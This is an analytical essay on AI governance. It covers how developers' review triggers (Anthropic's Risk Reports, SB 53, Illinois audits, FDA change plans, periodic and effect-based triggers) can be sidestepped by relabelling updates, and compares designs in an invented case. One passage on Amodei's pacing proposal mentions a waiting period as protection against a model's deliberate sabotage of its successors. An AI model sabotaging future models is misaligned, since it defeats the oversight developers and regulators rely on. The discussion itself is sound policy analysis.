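A schedule is harder to avoid by relabelling because the report covers every public model, whether Anthropic calls it new, an update or a preview. Outsiders can also check a schedule more easily than they can check effective compute.

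But a schedule responds slowly to a sudden jump. Suppose that two months after a Risk Report, Anthropic released a model with eight times the effective compute of the last one it had fully assessed. The old rule would have required a comprehensive assessment. Under the new one, the next report could be four months away. Anthropic promises a separate analysis if it determines that a public model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, but the company decides what counts as significant. For risky internal models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model qualifies.

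Anthropic has since loosened the baseline for this separate analysis. In version 3.0, it compared new public models with those in the latest Risk Report. By version 3.4, it compared them with every model whose relevant risks it had publicly analysed, including in a system card. If each release had a system card and was only slightly more capable than the last, none would need a separate analysis. The next Risk Report would still cover the accumulated change, which is a good reason to have a schedule as well. In the changelog, Anthropic says only that it "refines our approach" to these updates, though it also published a marked-up copy.

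Version 3.4 also allows a Risk Report to describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date could wait about seven months for its first Risk Report.

The schedule protects better against relabelling and gradual change, but less well against sudden jumps. The consequences have weakened more clearly, because Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause and can now report a high level of risk and still proceed if it explains why. GovAI doubts that such a report would provoke the same reaction as a broken promise to pause. It also notes that the old promise had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards, and that Anthropic has not lowered the safeguards it already uses.

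Developers can also lengthen the interval between required tests. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. The change weakened the requirement, but the company announced it and gave a plausible reason, so outsiders could judge it.

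### What the law requires when a framework changes

Zhu explains that SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days after a material modification to publish the changed framework with a justification. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed.

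A developer can probably meet these duties without identifying each changed commitment. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. According to the framework's changelog for March 2026, the company revised the risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". The changelog doesn't show whether the tiers became stricter, and readers can't check because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions.

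Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that without changelogs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has adapted its commitments or weakened them. A full list would have shown that DeepMind removed "can" from its threshold and that Anthropic dropped its compute trigger. It would also have shown that OpenAI's exemption for distilled and fine-tuned models was new in April 2025, a change the company left out of its changelog. For version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the list would have had 86 entries, which would be tedious to write but much less work than rewriting the policy.

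The best evidence for the proposal comes from a small revision, version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, which contained five material changes. The marked-up copy showed all five, but by the strict standard the company's written summaries left out two. Zhu argues that a marked-up copy would satisfy the proposed duty. However, nothing Anthropic published stated whether those two changes tightened or loosened the policy, and in a complete rewrite almost every line would be marked. A list of changes, each labeled as tightening or loosening the policy, would be more useful.

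Simply making changelogs longer might achieve little. Zhu found that silence tended to be lower where developers listed more items, but this pattern nearly vanishes after controlling for the number of changes. DeepMind in April 2026 and Microsoft in February 2026 each listed six items, but their strict silence rates were 48% and 86%.

The developer would still decide which changes were material and whether they tightened or loosened the rules. DeepMind could list its new threshold as a clarification, but critics would at least know which sentence to compare. A list also can't stop a developer from weakening its rules, as Meta openly did in its announcement about high-risk models.

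### Why developers leave changes out

Zhu considers two explanations. One comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a specialised organisation, each group sees its own small departures from the rules, but nobody sees the total. Similarly, people writing a changelog may record the changes they meant to make, topic by topic, and miss individual commitments that changed along the way.

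The other explanation comes from work by John Meyer, Brian Rowan and Nils Brunsson on organisations that display formal rules to outsiders while doing something else in practice. Such an organisation would advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu thinks this fits the reporting gap between weakenings and strengthenings, which specialists' blind spots alone would not predict. But Zhu does not conclude that anyone meant to hide changes, since the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new parts.

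Blind spots probably account for more of the silence. If weakenings had been silent only as often as strengthenings, the 252 silent changes would have been fewer by about 33, or 13%. Developers also did not clearly announce 62% of their additions, although a company trying to impress outsiders would have good reason to mention them.

The evidence for deliberate display is also indirect, because Zhu compared the companies' documents rather than their actions. A developer could continue a practice after dropping the commitment from its framework, or ignore a commitment that is still there.

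## Trigger designs that are harder to avoid

A well-worded trigger can reduce what an organisation gains by choosing a label that avoids review. It can't make an unwilling organisation honest, because developers can rewrite their own frameworks and agencies can misjudge their own tools. Few AI rules have been in force long enough to show which designs best reduce that gain, so much of the evidence comes from environmental law, banking and medical devices.

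### Coverage by default, and definitions based on effect

Most triggers describe the systems they cover, which encourages operators to describe theirs as something else. A rule can instead cover every system an organisation uses and list the exceptions. Under such a rule, Canada's immigration department could not have left Chinook unassessed by arguing that it makes no decisions. The department would have needed an exception, such as one for spreadsheets that only display information, and Chinook's flags would have weakened its case for one.

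The European Law Institute's proposal comes close to this design, because it would screen every decision-making system that is on neither of its two lists. It leaves legislators to fill in the lists, but for the exempt list it suggests widely used systems whose risks are well known and manageable, and national security systems unsuited to public scrutiny. It also includes a narrow exception for emergencies. An authority may skip the prior assessment if the delay would significantly harm the system's purpose and the risk of going ahead doesn't outweigh the risk of waiting. It must then carry out the assessment as soon as it starts using the system.

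This design depends on keeping the exceptions up to date. In April 2009 the US Minerals Management Service approved BP's plan for an exploratory well in the Gulf of Mexico under a categorical exclusion. The well blew out a year later, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig and causing a vast oil spill. The exclusion dated from the 1980s, before drilling in very deep water was common, but it still applied to a well under almost a mile of water. An expiry date would have made officials reconsider the exclusion as drilling changed. The agency had studied the wider area, though, and a closer look at this well might not have found the faults behind the blowout.

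A rule that covers only some systems can define them by what they do. New York City's amended surveillance law does this when it separates technologies that differ in function. Renaming a system doesn't avoid such a definition, but people can disagree about effects that nobody has observed yet. The definition works best with features that an inspector can check before launch, such as whether a hiring tool produces a score or whether a model can run commands on other computers. It also doesn't account for growth in use, since a tool that handles a hundred times as many people may still have the same function.

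### Baselines, dates and overlapping triggers

Measuring change from the assessed baseline stops small updates from adding up unnoticed, as in the earlier fourfold example. This requires a quantity the operator can measure, which Anthropic lacked for fine-tuning.

A periodic trigger requires review at fixed intervals, regardless of what has changed. Anthropic's Risk Reports work this way. Illinois will also require large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). A schedule resists relabelling but, as with the Risk Reports, can be slow to catch a sudden jump. It also doesn't help if the operator decides that the whole rule doesn't apply. New York's hiring law, for example, requires a yearly audit, but only of tools that the employer considers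 covered.

The European Law Institute proposes reviewing systems both at set times and when certain changes occur. An authority would review a system after six months of use, unless it had done so in the previous three months, and then every two years. It would review the system sooner if a change, including a change in the staff who use it, might have substantial, unforeseen negative effects. For example, the same software becomes riskier if experienced officers leave and their replacements trust every score.

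Having several triggers helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a rule has three triggers, based on function, growth and the date, and each would catch 60% of the systems that need a review. If they fail independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. But if all three depend on one form that a product manager fills in, a single misleading answer could keep all three from firing, and the combined rate could stay at 60%.

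### Screening every change and publishing the answer

A short screening review applies a few questions to every change and sends only the doubtful changes for full assessment, so the operator can't decide that a change is too minor for anyone to look at. How well this works depends on the questions. In the European Law Institute's samples, irreversible effects add at least three risk points and a secret algorithm at least one. But an authority can subtract eight points if another authority has assessed a "very similar" system, so an official could cancel several warnings just by claiming that similarity. The Institute offers the numbers only as examples and considers the weighting partly a political choice.

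Publishing a negative screening determination doesn't start a review by itself, but it lets outsiders see the reason and gives them something specific to dispute. The Idaho logging road case, for example, was about the Forest Service's finding that the road would have no significant impact. To protect secrets, the Institute would let authorities edit the public version while sending the full version to a supervisor. If someone complains that an authority skipped a required assessment, the supervisor would normally have three months to decide, and could order the authority to stop using the system.

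### Pilots that expire

A fixed time limit, which M-25-21 lacks, stops a trial from continuing without review only if exceeding the limit has a consequence. Under EU law, a real-world test that runs too long counts as a launch, whereas San Francisco's police may keep using a tool unless the city's supervisors vote against it.

An operator could end one pilot and start another under a new name, so the period should run from the system's first use on real cases. A fixed period causes the most difficulty for trials of rare events. A hospital that sees a disease twice a month would have about 12 cases after six months, too few to judge the software. Extensions are reasonable for such trials if someone other than the project's manager approves them.

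### An outside judge and a ban on splitting

Moving the decision outside the product team reduces the pressure to find that no review is due. For high-risk systems, the European Law Institute proposes that an expert board audit the assessment. The supervisor would choose the members through an open competition, and members could not have ties to the authority or its suppliers. The board could inspect the source code and test the system itself. This would be expensive, and nobody has tried the full scheme.

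Some evidence suggests that independence helps. The law professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared two US departments that planned to put radio chips in travel documents in the mid-2000s. Both had the same legal duty to assess the effects on privacy. The State Department's assessment of electronic passports was cursory. The Department of Homeland Security's assessment of a border programme was more thorough, which the researchers attributed partly to its expert and relatively independent privacy office. The two cases show that the same trigger can produce very different reviews. They can't separate the effect of the privacy office from the other differences between the departments.

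US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and the law has two rules against splitting them into smaller ones. If a customer pays in $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon, the bank generally has to add the two together and file a report. A customer who spreads deposits over several days to avoid the report commits a crime.

The adding-up rule requires no evidence of motive and barely affects innocent customers. The criminal ban on splitting deposits has caused more trouble, because it applies even to honestly earned money, though it was mainly aimed at money launderers. US tax investigators used it to seize money from many small businesses, and a 2017 audit by a Treasury inspector general found that the money came from legal sources in about 91% of the sampled cases. An AI rule could likewise add up related updates automatically, but reserve penalties for operators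 who conceal what they did.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators have another way of handling frequent updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. AI software may change too often for that, so the FDA also accepts a "predetermined change control plan", which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews both together. Under guidance on AI software from December 2024, the plan has three parts:

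- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the results a new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

For example, a plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, provided it still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a test set. If the new version finds 92%, the manufacturer records the result and ships the version without another application. If it finds 88%, the manufacturer can't ship it under the plan. Training the software to find tumours would need a new application, because changes must stay within the device's intended use.

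This design limits arguments about what counts as an update, because the FDA and the manufacturer settle this beforehand. The law also protects the baseline that the FDA assessed. Manufacturers often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has a plan, they must compare theirs with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under the plan.

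There is more evidence about how many manufacturers use these plans than about the results. In February 2020 the FDA authorised an early device with a plan, a program that guides staff in taking ultrasound images of the heart. By mid-2025 the agency had listed more than 1,200 AI devices, but only a small minority had a plan. Perhaps most manufacturers rarely retrain their software, or find that an occasional new application costs less than a plan. Because manufacturers don't file an application for each change under a plan, the public has little data on how many changes they have made or whether any harmed patients.

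The method would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A stroke detector does one task and can be tested against known answers, whereas an update that improves a chatbot's coding may also improve its hacking. A plan could safely cover changes to speed or layout, but few changes to training. The FDA can also reject a weak plan, while frontier developers mostly approve their own.

### One model through a year of updates

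An invented case shows how the designs differ. A company finishes a full review of a coding model on 1 January, then updates the model on the first of every month, increasing its effective compute by 25% each time. From 1 February, staff use the newest version for real work, which the company calls testing. The April update lets the model run commands on other computers. On 1 September, 500 customers get a preview, and general release follows on 1 December. The company calls every version an update, although by December the effective compute is almost 12 times the January figure (1.25¹¹ ≈ 11.6).

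| Design | Next full review due | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each "new" model at general release | Never | The company calls the December version an update |
| Fourfold growth since the previous version | Never | Each update adds only 25% |
| Coverage by default | 1 February | Staff start real work with an unreviewed version, and no exception applies |
| Definition based on effect | 1 April | The model can now act on other computers |
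| Short screening of every change | 1 April | The checks in February and March find only minor changes |
| Change control plan | 1 April | The plan covers speed and accuracy but not the new function |
| Staff trial that expires after 90 days | 2 May | The trial began on 1 February |
| Periodic trigger every six months | 1 July | Six months have passed since the last review |
| Fourfold growth since the assessed baseline | 1 August | The seventh update brings the total to about 4.8 times |
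| Ban on splitting, added to the previous-version rule | 1 August | The updates count together, if somebody enforces the ban |
| Several triggers: effect, date and baseline | 1 April | The earliest one applies |
| Published negative determinations | None by itself | From February, outsiders can read why the company did no review |
| Judge outside the product team | None by itself | The judge decides disputed cases, such as the April update |

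If the April update had not added the new function, neither the definition based on effect nor the change control plan would ever have required a review. The date and baseline triggers would still have applied that summer. Combining these two triggers with a test of function therefore protects against both new abilities and gradual growth.

In this case, a ten-week review that begins on 1 April ends on 10 June, after the company has released two more updates. The rule therefore has to specify whether releases stop during the review. A sensible compromise would allow urgent repairs but hold back new abilities, and make the April version the new baseline.

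### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, adds an outside check on how developers apply their own rules. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify if that is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and explain each deviation. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. Neither California nor New York requires such audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

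The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. To limit this conflict of interest, the law bars other financial ties and fees that depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor must also get unredacted documents, which should let it read a developer's reasons for deciding that an update needed no report. Outsiders usually can't see those reasons.

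Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. Levi and colleagues say it covers compliance with the Act's obligations in general, while DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini limit it to the requirements on safety frameworks. Under the narrower reading, a missing report on a "substantially modified" model might fall outside the audit. But if the developer's framework defines that term, as California requires, the auditor could still check whether the developer followed its own definition.

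An auditor can do little when a trigger is defined so vaguely that a developer can't violate it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticizes SB 53 on related grounds, saying that it sets no minimum standard for a developer's commitments and lets a company drop one by publishing a new policy. Illinois shares much of this structure, so its audits are more likely to catch a developer that ignores a clear trigger than one that wrote a weak trigger.

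The audits will also come late. In the invented case, an auditor who arrived the following January would learn of the missed April review nine months after it was due. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

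### Protection for whistleblowers

Staff know what colleagues called a model and why, even if nobody wrote it down. The public learned of Microsoft's unapproved Bing test in India from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, rather than from a periodic report or audit.

Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. They must send monthly updates to any employee who reports a concern and quarterly summaries to their officers and directors. This makes it harder for one manager to suppress a complaint about a mislabelled model. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

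California's whistleblower protections are narrower than their supporters wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 limited who is eligible. The main provisions protect employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices that a major upgrade was released as a minor update might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law may still help. Wider eligibility would lead to some mistaken complaints, but a company that has recorded its reasons for classifying updates could answer most of them quickly.

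### Advice on carrying out SB 53

California still has to decide how to implement SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., November 2026) describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report identifies early choices that will shape the law for years, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also urges the state to build its evaluation capacity, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

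The amount of detail California expects in each framework affects triggers most directly. If it expected examples of updates that do and don't need a report, companies would find it harder to decide case by case whether to report. Checking those decisions takes people with technical skill, who are scarce and often move between AI companies and government. One of the Carnegie authors has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives developers' summaries of risks from internal use.

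The state also needs a way to replace a trigger that stops working. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor commissioned before SB 53, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends being able to change the metric as well as the number. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general update its definitions, but the final law only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum. That process is slower, but it makes it harder for a developer to get a threshold quietly raised.

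### A wait before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace frontier development. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Because this trigger applies before release, it would have covered IM1, which OpenAI never planned to release.

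Amodei's speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The delay would give people time to test the model before its mistakes, or any deliberate sabotage, could affect its successors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen it.

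Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect of a waiting period using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that favours a much longer slowdown. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, and calls this assumption generous.

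That assumption matters because Amodei's wording could be disputed in the same way as "substantially modified". In the invented case, the company could argue that no monthly update was significantly more capable than the last, and so never wait. If every update had to wait 60 to 90 days, the company's researchers would be using a version two or three updates old, with 36% to 49% less effective compute than the newest. Comparing each new model with the most recent one that completed the wait would stop a series of small updates from avoiding it indefinitely.

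Developers could also dispute what counts as improving future models. Using a new model to write monitoring software is safety work, but the same code might help engineers run larger training jobs. The embedded evaluators whom Amodei proposes could check how staff use a model during the wait, and a written rule would be hard to enforce without them.

### Do wide triggers only produce paperwork?

Critics of wide triggers argue that they bury the few important cases under routine forms. Environmental law gives this objection some support. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the Forest Service took an average of 177 days in 2012 to complete a categorical exclusion, which was supposed to be the quick route, and 565 days to complete an environmental assessment. If screening an AI update took 177 days, developers would have a strong reason to reclassify the update to avoid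 screening.

But screening can be quick. In the same study, Energy Department officials said that their exclusions usually took a day or two. The gap between the two agencies suggests that the burden depends heavily on what a screening has to contain, although it doesn't measure wasted work, because the agencies approve different kinds of projects and the Forest Service's figure is elapsed time. The auditors also found that agencies had little data on the costs and benefits of their reviews, which makes it hard to say whether the trigger is too broad.

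Short screening can save a lot of staff time. Suppose a company makes 400 changes a year and a full review takes 10 weeks of staff time. Reviewing everything would take 4,000 weeks. If every change got a two-hour screening and 5% went on to full review, the screenings would take 20 weeks and the 20 full reviews another 200. Even if each screening took two working days, the total would be only 360 weeks.

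Besides taking time, dismissing 380 changes a year may lead people to stop reading them carefully. The Deepwater Horizon exclusion shows how a routine classification can outlast the reasons for it. An outside auditor could guard against this by repeating a random 5% of the dismissed screenings, or 19 a year. If 10% of the dismissals were wrong, the auditor would have about an 87% chance of picking at least one wrong dismissal.
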